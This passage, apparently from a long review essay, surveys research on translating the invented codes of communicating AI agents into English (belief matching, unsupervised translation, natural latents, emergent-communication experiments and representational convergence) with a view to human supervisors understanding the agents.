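where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, and E averages over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur. To translate a neuralese message, the program scores every human message in its list and picks the one with the lowest q.

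The divergence is harsher than total variation distance. On the eight-step scale, "low" gives zero probability to steps 5 and 6, which "zop" allows, so the divergence is infinite. Silence scores 1 bit, so by this criterion it is a better translation than either word. Infinite scores are less of a problem in practice because real words have vague boundaries.

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by use, which treats two messages as equivalent if they lead the listener to take the same action. They illustrated the difference with a game about three shapes. One language names each shape. The other has only "few", for the shape with few sides, and "many", for a hexagon and another many-sided shape. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The few-sided shape and the hexagon are large, and the other many-sided shape is small.

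Matching by belief translates "hexagon" as "many", which is vague but true. Matching by use translates it as "few", because only that word guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. The listener then does the right thing but believes something false about the shape. That may be acceptable if the aim is for people and machines to work together, but it defeats the purpose if someone is reading the messages to find out what the machines know. A translation matched by use also depends on the task, so if the lever depended on colour instead of size, "hexagon" might need a different translation even though its meaning had not changed.

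Matching by belief protects performance too, as the researchers proved for a simplified game with one message and one action. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the listener always picks the action that looks best given its belief. The argument runs as follows:

1. If q is at most D, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the total variation distance between the original and translated beliefs averages at most √(D/2).
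2. When two beliefs are a distance δ apart, the expected reward of any action differs by at most δ between them.
3. The listener might overrate the action it picks by δ and underrate the best one by δ, so it loses at most 2δ, or √(2D) on average.

For example, when D = 0.02, the translation loses at most 0.2 of the reward. At D = 0.5 it could lose the entire reward of 1, so the guarantee is only useful for fairly good translations. The guarantee also doesn't work in reverse, since the hexagon example shows that perfect actions can accompany false beliefs.

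Conventional machine translation picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where a message occurs. Andreas and colleagues gave the example of a difficult equation, to which most people respond "not sure" or "dunno". A machine that can solve it might send a message meaning "yes", which a frequency-based method would translate as "not sure". They also showed that matching by belief can recover "yes" even if few people ever say it, provided that some human strategy uses messages with the same meaning as the machine's and that people with other strategies use different messages.

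The researchers tested the method on a colour game, a game with photographs of birds, and a driving game in which two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. They recorded people playing nearly 400 rounds of the driving game and exchanging more than 2,000 messages. The listener had to say which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers.

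| Game | Machine speaker, machine listener | English speaker, English listener | Neuralese put into English by belief | Neuralese put into English by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

In the colour game, the translated messages worked slightly better than English speakers' own descriptions. The machines had apparently found a better strategy than people, and enough of it survived translation to help. In the driving game, translation lost nearly everything. Machines understood each other 85% of the time, but the English translations were only a little better than guessing.

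Translating from English into neuralese was harder than the reverse for colours and birds, with scores of 0.73 and 0.60, and about as hard for driving, at 0.61. When machines and simulated human players drove together using the translator, they completed 67% of their trips, the same as with the frequency-based method and slightly more than the 64% with random translations.

The English listener in these tests was a statistical model of a person, so the scores are an estimate of how well people would do. The model agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time in the colour game and 77% in the other two.

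A likely reason for the poor driving result is that the program could only choose from messages that people had already sent, which for colours were single words. It could not compose new phrases the way we did for "zop", though Andreas and colleagues suggested this as future work. Belief matching therefore finds the best available phrase, which is sometimes poor. A driving message may also convey a plan in addition to a position, and a plan is hard to recover from beliefs about what the speaker saw.

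The method can also compare messages only in the situations the game produces. Two messages might lead to the same belief in all of those situations but to different beliefs in others. A follow-up paper, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), addressed this by determining what each message would pick out in other possible games as well as the original one.

### Translating without paired examples

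Andreas and colleagues could link every message to the situation that prompted it. A supervisor who has only a log of messages is more like someone trying to read Linear A. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied whether translation is still possible in that position. Their motivating example was the sperm whale, whose calls nobody can pair with English sentences.

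To translate whale communication, we first need to define a correct translation. One way is to imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and whale, and count a translation as correct if it matches hers. The aim is then to find, in a large set of candidate translators, one whose translations match hers or come close.

The method relies on how plausible the translations sound. A language model trained on a great deal of English gives each text a probability, and the probabilities reflect facts about the world as well as grammar. The researchers found that GPT-3 rated a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". If ρ(y) is the probability of an English text y, and f_θ is a candidate translator, the method picks the candidate that minimises

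Σ log( 1 / ρ(f_θ(x_i)) )

over all the messages x_i in the log. In other words, it picks the translator whose output is most believable overall.

A bad translator might produce believable sentences, but it has trouble staying believable over a longer text. In one of the paper's examples, a whale has just returned from a reef, and a faulty translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin". The first paragraph alone is about equally likely in either translation. Once a second paragraph mentions sea turtles at the reef, the faulty version becomes about 10,000 times less likely than the correct one. Over many texts, errors like this should rule out most wrong translators.

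The researchers analysed two simplified models of language. In the one with more structure, each sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Three Welsh sentences about fish illustrate how the relations give words away. The word *bwytaodd* appears in all of them, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and among the English sentences only "sharks eat sharks" repeats a noun, so *siarc* is probably "shark". The other words then fall into place. For this model, the researchers proved that with high probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most about

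log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

leaving out a constant factor. Here r is the number of things that the unknown language can mention, n is the number that English can mention, d is the average number of relations per thing in English, m is the number of sentences in the log, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which relations hold.

The second term shrinks as the log grows, but the first does not. Errors can remain however long you listen if speakers of the two languages have too little common ground or their languages are too simple. Doubling the agreement α cuts the first term to a quarter, and doubling the number of relations halves it. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, because each word has more connections that a translation must match.

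The other model has no grammar. It assumes only that a share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as someone dying three times tomorrow. The error is then at most about

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

again leaving out a constant. |T| is the number of different texts in the unknown language, and log |Θ| is the length of the description needed to single out one translator from the candidates. Translation works if the translator is simple compared with the language. The researchers also proved that no method can do much better than this in general.

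The simple codes from the naming games are hard to translate without seeing the colours. Suppose an agent has seven colour words, all equally common, and sends one at a time. These words can be matched to seven English colour words in 5,040 ways, and the log gives no reason to prefer any of them, because the words are equally common and never combine. Someone who could see the colour chips could easily learn the same code in an afternoon. The pressure towards simple codes therefore makes translation harder for anyone who has only the messages, though it helps people who can see what the messages refer to.

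Capable agents doing real tasks would presumably say more complicated things, which should make translation easier. But the theory assumes that a correct English translation exists and that the true translator is among the candidates. In the main analysis, translation is also lossless, so different messages always get different translations. Goldwasser and colleagues recognised that whales may talk about things that English has no words for, and suggested that the mermaid might then fall back on "(something about echolocation)". That would count as correct but tell us very little.

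Their proofs also concern how much data is enough in principle, not whether a computer could find the translator in a reasonable time. They tested the theory only on small artificial languages. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) have since applied translation without paired examples to codes that agents invented to describe photographs.

A translation that reads well may still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A supervisor whose only evidence is fluent English could miss errors in the same way, and would need an independent check, such as whether the translated messages predict what the agents do next.

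### When one agent's concepts fit another's

Both methods assume that a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same world. Each model explains the agent's observations using *latent variables*, quantities that the agent doesn't observe directly. For someone who sees only the movements of gas molecules, temperature is a latent variable. (A latent variable is part of an agent's model, while a latent channel is a means of sending messages.) The problem is to determine when Alice's latent variables can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's are.

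The theorem rests on two assumptions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of a gas. The agents must agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Each agent's latent variable must also account for everything that connects the two observations, so that once you know its value, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any better. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

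Alice also needs *redundancy*, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out the value of her latent variable. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to a natural latent, since any fair-sized region reveals the temperature of the whole, and distant regions are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure Bob's latent variable determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

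Bob's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice's latent variable can be read off X₁ alone and also off X₂ alone, then it is shared information, so Bob's contains it. Conversely, Bob is allowed to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since either one trivially accounts for the connection. Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so each observation alone must determine her latent variable.

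The eight-step scale has a natural latent if we add a second gauge that always shows the same step as the first. The step is that latent, because either gauge reveals it and nothing else connects them. "Zop" is not a natural latent, because knowing that the step is between 3 and 6 doesn't account for the gauges showing exactly the same step. But either gauge alone reveals whether "zop" applies, so anyone whose model fully accounts for the connection between the gauges can work it out too. People whose model includes all eight steps can therefore understand "zop" even though their vocabulary has only "low" and "high".

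The guarantee holds in only one direction, so for oversight it matters whose concept is a natural latent. If the machine's concept is natural, people whose own concept accounts for the same observations can work out the machine's. If only the human concept is natural, people can still recover it from what the machine represents, but the machine's concept may contain detail that the human model doesn't capture.

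Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell proved that the result degrades gradually when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. In their worked example, Carol has a biased coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority, compared with a full bit before learning anything.

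Agents might also tend to talk about natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the whole connection between the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that a system which has to predict one thing from another through a bottleneck of limited capacity will often come to represent natural latents. A narrow communication channel is such a bottleneck, so the idea would support the hopeful reading of the colour experiments. But Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an intuition, not a theorem, and agents rewarded only for utility may have no reason to communicate all the information in a natural latent.

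The assumption that the agents agree on the observations is the weakest part of the case. The result holds despite small errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, despite small disagreements about probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a LessWrong post, gives a counterexample in which two agents make almost identical predictions and each has a natural latent, but the latents contain quite different information. The post also offers a partial fix, which builds the latent by resampling each part of the data given the rest. This method works on the counterexample but gives a weaker guarantee in general. A commenter on the post doubted that agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in the contrived way the counterexample requires.

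The reader may be right about two similar agents. But if an AI system predicts some part of the world much better than people do, the disagreement would not be small, and the theorem would apply only where the two still agree.

Many things also have no natural latent. A person's height and weight are related, but neither determines any quantity that accounts for the relation. Where natural latents do exist, the theorem concerns concepts, not words, so people would still have to find out which messages refer to which concepts, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. This takes the kind of evidence that the translation methods need.

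### A checklist for translation

In practice, people can expect to translate an invented code if four conditions hold:

- **A shared world.** The messages are about things that people can also observe, directly or through records and instruments. Where agents use features that people cannot sense, even a perfect translator might have nothing better to offer than "(something about echolocation)".
- **Shared distinctions.** People can tell apart the cases that the code separates, whether or not they have a word for each. In the colour games, the 330 chips come from a chart made for human eyes, so this condition holds from the start.
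- **Enough observed use.** The best evidence is a record of messages together with the situations in which agents sent them, like the 25 words that Chaabouni and colleagues sampled for every chip. Without the situations, the log has to be long and the code rich enough for its words to constrain one another.
- **A human phrase of bearable length.** "Upper half of low or lower half of high" is tolerable once. A supervisor who has to read thousands of such phrases will want to shorten them, and shortening this one to "low" leaves the reader's belief half wrong.

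## Does the result hold for subjects richer than colour?

Colour is an unusually good subject for finding agreement between people and machines. The chips vary in only three dimensions, so there are fairly few ways to divide them into compact groups. The distances between them come from CIELAB, so they already reflect human eyesight. The space of colours is also irregular, which makes some places better than others for a boundary between two words. For example, the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so the lightness of the most vivid chips rises and falls around the circle of hues.

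If the hue circle were perfectly even, moving every boundary by the same amount would not change efficiency. Its unevenness may help to explain why real languages could be distinguished by their efficiency from the copies that Imel and Zaslavsky shifted around the circle. People also mention some colours more often than others, which favours some boundaries and may be part of the explanation.

An agent that plans deliveries or writes software will talk mostly about things that have far more dimensions than colour and no equivalent of CIELAB. Simple examples show how this could affect the argument.

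### When many codes are equally good

Suppose agents have four words for wind directions, every direction is equally common, and an error of ten degrees is equally bad everywhere. The most efficient four-word code divides the compass into equal quarters, but the quarters can start anywhere. Sailors might centre their words on north, east, south and west, while the agents might centre theirs on north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. All such codes use 2 bits and are equally informative, so the Information Bottleneck gives no reason to expect one over another.

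Two such codes, each turned to a random position, have an average gNID of 0.36, close to the 0.38 average for the random colour vocabularies that Carlsson and colleagues classed as unlike any human language. The compass codes are still easy to translate, since "between north and east" is an ordinary English phrase, but their efficiency doesn't make them resemble human vocabularies.

The steering example from Tucker and colleagues has the same symmetry. Every cut through the middle of the circle gives a pair of words, and all these pairs are equally informative about the angle of the wheel. One cut separates roughly forwards from roughly backwards, which is some help in driving straight. Another separates left from right and runs through the middle of the acceptable range, so the driver can't tell from either word whether the car is going straight.

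With more dimensions, more codes can be equally informative. Suppose objects have ten independent yes-or-no features, such as large or small and metal or not metal, with each answer equally likely. A team with only two words could use them to report any one of the ten features, and each of these codes carries exactly 1 bit. If two teams each pick a feature at random, they will agree one time in ten. Otherwise their gNID is 1, the maximum.

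These are only the tidy codes, and any division of the 1,024 objects into equal halves also carries 1 bit. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ such divisions. The tidy codes have an advantage if the speaker's perception is a little unreliable. A code for whether the number of yes answers is odd or even fails whenever she misreads any one feature, while a code for size fails only when she misreads the size. But the ten single-feature codes are still tied with each other.

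Agents have the most freedom to differ when they have to compress a lot, and that freedom shrinks gradually as the vocabulary grows. With 32 words, a team could report five of the ten features, and there are 252 ways to choose them. Two teams would rarely choose the same five, but on average half of the features they report would match. With 1,024 words, every object gets its own name, and there is only one way to do that.

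A translator can cope with this kind of difference if people can see the features. A translator who saw the objects along with the words, and knew that the code conveyed a single feature, could identify that feature from a dozen random examples more than 99% of the time. If the code could divide the objects in any way, the translator would have to see nearly every object.

The example is less favourable than the real world in one respect, because its features are independent and real features are not. Things with feathers usually also have beaks and wings, so a code that reports any one of the three conveys roughly the same information. Bundles like this break ties, and they are also where natural latents are most likely to exist. How much features are bundled is an empirical question, and it probably varies a lot between subjects. The features of animals, for example, are more bundled than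 the settings in a piece of software.

### Family terms

Kinship is a human subject in which efficiency clearly fails to determine the categories. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* adapts the Information Bottleneck to 32 relatives, from grandparents to grandchildren, and estimates how often people mention each one from texts in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. The researchers proved that

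L = H(U) − C + E[ D_KL( q̃ ‖ q ) ]

Here L is the information lost in communication, H(U) is the listener's uncertainty about the relative before hearing anything, and C is the complexity of the code. The last term is the average gap between the ideal interpretation of each word, q̃, and the listener's actual interpretation, q. If the listener interprets every word ideally, the gap is zero and the code lies on the line L = H(U) − C, which is the limit of efficiency.

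A code can be perfectly efficient by this standard whichever relatives share a word. For example, suppose people mention four siblings equally often: an older brother, a younger brother, an older sister and a younger sister. English groups them by sex. Indonesian has common words that group them by age. A third code could group older brothers with younger sisters, and younger brothers with older sisters. All three codes use 1 bit, lose 1 bit and are perfectly efficient.

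The result differs from colour because the researchers left perceptual confusion out of the calculation, a reasonable decision since people rarely mistake one relative for another. In the colour model, grouping similar colours is efficient because the speaker has only a blurred idea of the chip. Without that blur, grouping similar relatives has no advantage over grouping dissimilar ones. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012) measured the complexity of a kinship system by the number of logical rules needed to define its terms. That measure would count against the third code, which takes longer to define. So whether efficient codes resemble ours depends partly on which notion of simplicity the agents follow.

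The researchers also trained neural networks to name the relatives. The networks' codes came closer to the efficient line than a human system does when the listener makes errors 1% of the time. But the comparison covered only efficiency and accuracy, not which relatives shared a word. Unlike the colour networks of 2021, these networks didn't settle at a human level of complexity by themselves. Their vocabularies kept growing during training, and the researchers stopped at the point where accuracy was closest to that of human communication.

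### Naming photographs

The tie argument shows what could go wrong, but photographs are a better guide to how much does go wrong, because they contain the bundles of features that real objects have. Tucker and colleagues used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs in which about 36 English speakers had named the main object in each picture. The names vary, so for one photograph most people wrote "bird" and some wrote "duck".

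The most common answers gave 442 different names. The researchers trained the agents only on photographs with a random fifth of these names. They then tested the agents on photographs that nobody had described with any of the training names, so the agents had to talk about kinds of thing they had never seen. An existing image-recognition network had already converted each photograph into 512 numbers. Speaker received a noisy version of the numbers for one photograph and sent a message, and Listener had to pick that photograph out of two.

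The researchers used the same three-part objective as in their colour game, but kept the penalty on complexity small and varied the reward for informativeness. Agents with more informative codes did better on the unfamiliar photographs. In the hardest test, with 32 photographs to choose from, agents that combined four symbols in a message were right about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as agents with ordinary separate symbols.

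The agents generalised because similar things had similar messages. In one code, an unfamiliar sheep got a message close to those for dogs and horses. Under the same small complexity penalty, agents whose symbols were not related in this way never did better than guessing. They communicated only after the researchers removed the penalty.

The researchers compared the codes with English in two ways. Both used GloVe, which represents each English word as a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The vector for "dog" is therefore close to the one for "horse" and far from the one for "table".

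As one comparison, the researchers built a simple translator by fitting a linear mapping between the agents' message vectors and the GloVe vectors for the English names of the same photographs. They then replaced Speaker with a simulated English speaker, passed its words through the mapping, and measured how often Listener chose the right photograph. Accuracy rose as the agents' code became more informative, then levelled off once the code was about as informative as English names.

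For the other comparison, the researchers sampled 100 photographs and measured how far apart each pair was in the agents' code and in GloVe. If the two sets of distances rank the pairs similarly, the code and English treat the same things as alike. The correlation was around zero for uninformative codes, rose as codes became more informative, and fell once they were more informative than English.

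The agents' naming therefore most resembled English at a particular level of detail, and agents that conveyed more than English names do were less like English speakers. A developer could aim for that level, as the researchers did by adjusting the rewards, but work that requires more detail would push an agent past it.

The more detailed codes may still have been translatable despite the fall in the distance measure. The researchers measured the informativeness of English by the single names people gave, but English speakers can say more with a phrase, such as "a brown duck standing on one leg" instead of "duck". The peak would presumably move if the comparison allowed phrases, though the experiment did not test this.

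The levelling off is also less reassuring than it looks, because the translator worked from English into the agents' code. An English name is no harder to express in a code that also draws finer distinctions. Someone supervising the agents needs to translate their code into English, and a single English name would lose those distinctions.

English also helped shape the game, because the two photographs shown in training always had different most-common English names. Listener therefore never had to tell one "dog" from another, and a code with one word for each English name was enough for perfect play. Agents learning a real job probably won't train under this restriction, since the job might depend on telling two dogs apart.

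The same researchers also tried a task with movement. Speaker saw a target on a two-dimensional map and could send one message at the start. Listener could not see the target and was rewarded for getting close to it. Agents with complex codes divided the map into many small regions and did nearly as well as agents that could send continuous messages. As the penalty on complexity increased, the regions merged, which the researchers compared to people giving compass directions instead of exact coordinates. They did not compare the regions with how people divide up a map. But anyone who can see the map can understand a region, so this code would be easy to translate wherever the boundaries fell.

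### Translating codes about photographs

The translator for ManyNames learned from paired examples, since every photograph came with English names. Levy and colleagues tried to translate without such pairs. Their agents played with about 118,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five English captions each. Speaker sent six symbols from a set of 64, then an end symbol, and Listener had to find the photograph among ten. The researchers varied how they chose the nine distractors and trained separate agents for each version.

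| Game or comparison | Source of the distractors, for a photograph of a giraffe | Listener's accuracy with ten photographs | BLEU score of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any photographs, such as a fire hydrant | 80% | 6.9 |
| Inter-category | A different category for each distractor | 78% | 9.2 |
| Supercategory | The same broad group, such as a cow | 77% | 6.1 |
| Category | The same category, so other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 |
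| Untrained agents | | 14% | 0.07 |
| Chinese captions | | | 5.7 |

To build the translator, the researchers took a language model already trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages and the English captions, without pairing messages with captions. They then improved it by back-translation, in which the model translates a message into English and back and learns from the difference between the result and the original.

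BLEU, the main measure of quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many runs of one to four words it shares with a human reference. No correct translation of an agent's message existed, so the researchers compared each translation with the five captions of the photograph that Speaker had seen and kept the best score.

Scores between 6 and 9 are very low for a translation system. But the same system scored only 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions of the photographs into English, and Chinese is certainly translatable. The comparison isn't exact, because the system had fewer Chinese captions to learn from, about 30,000. Still, a low score for the agents' codes evidently reflects the method as much as the codes.

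The untrained agents' messages carried almost no information, and their translations had almost no overlap with the reference captions, which shows that the translator was picking up something real from the trained agents. This is a weak baseline, though, because a system that ignored the messages and always produced a typical caption, such as one about a man in the street, would also share some words with the references. Another measure guards against this by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture. The translations scored between 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for the real captions, so the best of them were less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of the real captions.

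The translations themselves give a similar impression, usually getting the main object or theme right and the details wrong. For a photograph of a woman with a racket on a tennis court, the translation describes a man. Another translation replaces the truck behind two people with a bus, and a third adds a mouse to a table with a laptop. These examples come from the 1,000 best translations by BLEU, so the typical one is worse. Such errors barely lower the BLEU score, because changing "woman" to "man" leaves nearly every other word in place, but the changed word may be the one a supervisor cares about.

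A good translation can also get a low BLEU score, because captions record what people find worth mentioning in a photograph, which may not be what the agents were communicating. In the category game, where every photograph shows a giraffe, saying "giraffe" doesn't help identify the right one. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used features such as the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. A perfect translation might then be "large, seen from the left, pale background", which would share few words with any caption. This remains untested, but the agents in this game did use the fewest symbols.

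Some evidence doesn't depend on the translator. For the inter-category game, the researchers took photographs with only one labelled type of object and grouped them by the message they received. For two-thirds of the messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one of MSCOCO's 12 broad categories, such as animals or vehicles. For 23% of the messages, more than 90% did. So the messages only partly match human categories.

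Separate training runs seem to have produced different codes. The researchers checked whether the translators for different runs did well on the same photographs, and found almost no correlation, even within the same type of game. They concluded that each pair of agents develops its own structures. We would expect this from the example of the ten features, but the evidence is indirect, because each code also had its own separately trained translator. In any case, each new pair of agents needed a new translator.

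The supercategory game produced the most varied messages, and they were the hardest to translate. This doesn't contradict the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues that richer languages are easier to translate. In their proofs, a language is rich when its words enter into many relations, and a code can have varied messages without that. Between 93% and 99% of the messages in the test had already occurred in training, which suggests that the agents were mostly reusing fixed labels for kinds of photograph instead of composing new descriptions. Such labels are hard to decipher even when there are many of them.

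The translator also had English captions of the same collection of photographs. Someone trying to read the messages of agents at work would need a large body of English text about the same subject, which may not exist if the agents are doing something new.

### Harder games and larger groups

Some researchers think these experiments are too small and have run larger ones. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet and 200,000 of celebrities' faces. Listener had to pick the right photograph from among up to 1,023 distractors, while earlier studies rarely used more than a dozen or so. Speaker could send ten words from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages.

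When the researchers tested agents with 16 photographs, accuracy was above 99.7% with every code. With 1,024 photographs, accuracy was 87% for agents that had trained on 64 photographs at a time, 93% for those that had trained on 256, and 96% for those that had trained on 1,024. An easy test can hide large differences between codes, which is a reason for caution about any code that researchers have examined only in a small game.

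Harder games also need much more information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a message must carry more than nine bits on average for Listener to find the right photograph among 1,024 with 96% accuracy. The colour codes of 2021 never used more than 2.8 bits. An English noun chosen from the 442 names in ManyNames can carry at most 8.8 bits, and less in practice because some names are much more common than others, so people playing this game in English would have to use phrases. The agents' messages are much more detailed than Tucker's codes were when those codes were closest to English names.

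Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues found that a common measure of whether a code is systematic, which checks whether similar objects get similar messages, did not predict how well agents dealt with new photographs. So the usual signs of a language-like code may be poor guides when the subject is realistic. The researchers did not measure how closely their codes resembled human language.

A harder communication task can make codes more systematic if it requires agents to generalise. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, had agents describe sets of objects instead of single ones. A speaker who has to pick out one photograph can mention an incidental feature, such as a patch of colour, but this doesn't work when the message must cover many photographs of the same kind of bird. Codes became more systematic as messages had to cover more targets. Agents with real tasks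 would often need to talk about kinds of thing, which is some reason to expect them to use categories that people might recognise.

The agents may also inherit some of their categories from the networks that process the images. Levy's agents shared a network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs people have sorted into named categories, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that sharing it may limit how far their findings generalise. The network in *Emergent Communication at Scale* learned from the same photographs without the labels, so it received less information about human categories, though people had still chosen the photographs. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, reports that when agents in earlier work received raw pixels, their messages were highly ambiguous and their codes unstable. As with CIELAB, we can't tell how much of the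 resemblance would remain without the prepared inputs.

Another way to scale up is to add agents. In experiments with people, larger groups develop more systematic languages, perhaps because speakers can't rely on one partner's private habits. Chaabouni et al. (2022) found little or no such benefit from training more agents together. The agents' codes improved more reliably when speakers also imitated the most successful speakers.

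Later work has partly explained the failure. Rita, Strub and colleagues, in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), confirmed that adding identical agents didn't help, but found that larger groups developed more stable and structured codes when the agents learned at different speeds. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) still described the results for populations as mixed, with structure often failing to improve unless researchers add pressures of this kind.

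More recent results are more positive. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) made the simulation more like a human community. Each agent both speaks and listens, and learns only from its own conversations, without access to another agent's internal state. The listener also learns to reuse the word it has just heard when describing something similar. The games covered colours, the ManyNames photographs, faces and MSCOCO scenes. The researchers report that large populations converge on shared words, and that the more widely agents share a code, the easier it is to learn. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) makes the related claim that when agents communicate by sketching, their drawings become intelligible to strangers as the population grows.

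But the agents in such a population agree on words with each other, not with us. Toquebiau's team trained the agents without any human words and measured how often two of them chose the same word for the same scene. By the argument from ties, two populations could each reach complete agreement on a different code. A shared code would still be easier to translate than a separate code for each agent, because every conversation in the population would be evidence about the same set of words.

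## Do more capable systems draw distinctions people lack?

The agents in the colour and photograph games were small networks with one task each. A far more capable system may have categories closer to ours, because it has learned more about the world we share. It may also detect things that people miss, and its messages could then depend on distinctions that no human language makes. The finding that larger Speakers developed simpler colour codes doesn't settle this, because those Speakers had only the 330 chips to distinguish.

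### Strong models resemble one another

The best-known argument for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. The numbers differ between networks, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, these similarities converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

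For each input in a collection, their measure takes the *k* other inputs closest to it in each network's representation. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all the inputs. If *k* is 10 and a photograph of a harbour has four neighbours in common, its share is 0.4. Two networks score 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and objectives. They grouped the networks by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The networks that did well were more alike than those that did badly.

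They also compared vision networks, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received the pictures' captions. Language models that predicted text better had neighbours more like those of the vision networks, although the language models had trained only on text.

However, the score rose to only 0.16, which means the networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on a collection of 1,000 inputs, so the similarity is well above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

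Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each extra task rules out some representations that worked for the earlier ones, so fewer representations work for a system that does many tasks. A larger network is more likely to contain the best solution, whatever its design. Networks also tend towards simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. Similarly, in the example of ten yes-or-no features, a larger vocabulary left two teams less room to differ.

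Language models trained only on text represent the distances between colours much as people perceive them. Huh and colleagues reproduced this earlier finding, then built another map of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs. Both maps looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception. This is some evidence that a system could find human-like colour distances for itself, whereas in the naming games the researchers had put them in from the start. But sighted people wrote the text, and the cameras were built to record light for human eyes, so the similarity may partly come from human vision.

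Later papers dispute what the general trend means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Huh and colleagues had acknowledged that researchers disagree about how to measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), takes their work to suggest that part of the apparent convergence comes from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow.

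The critique also raises what philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. Suppose some part of a network responds to every dog in a test collection, and also to the occasional fox at dusk. Its activity correlates well with dogs, but that doesn't show whether the activity stands for "dog" or for "dog or fox at dusk". The methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't distinguish the two. A translator who relied on such a match could be right in every test and still translate the response to a fox as "dog".

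*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the statistics of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't be converging on them.

The argument has a larger gap when applied to translation, because Huh's scores compare machines with machines. Like the populations of agents that converged on shared words, the networks could agree with each other perfectly and still differ from people. Some of the agreement may also arise because developers often aim for systems that imitate human reasoning and performance. Huh and colleagues concede that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

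Huh and colleagues argue that models are becoming more like brains because both face the problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds. They cite earlier studies for this and make no new measurement. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which set out to test the idea, notes that they mention it only briefly, as additional support. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues (2023), however, reported that networks became worse models of primate vision as their accuracy rose. Similarity to people may therefore rise for a while as systems improve and then fall, much as the photograph codes were most like English at a particular level of detail.

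### Models can also draw fewer distinctions than people

A mismatch between people and machines doesn't necessarily mean that the machine draws distinctions people lack. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) studies how people and language models balance detail against compression. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. That keeps what matters, but people also keep a good deal of other detail so they can use it later for other purposes.

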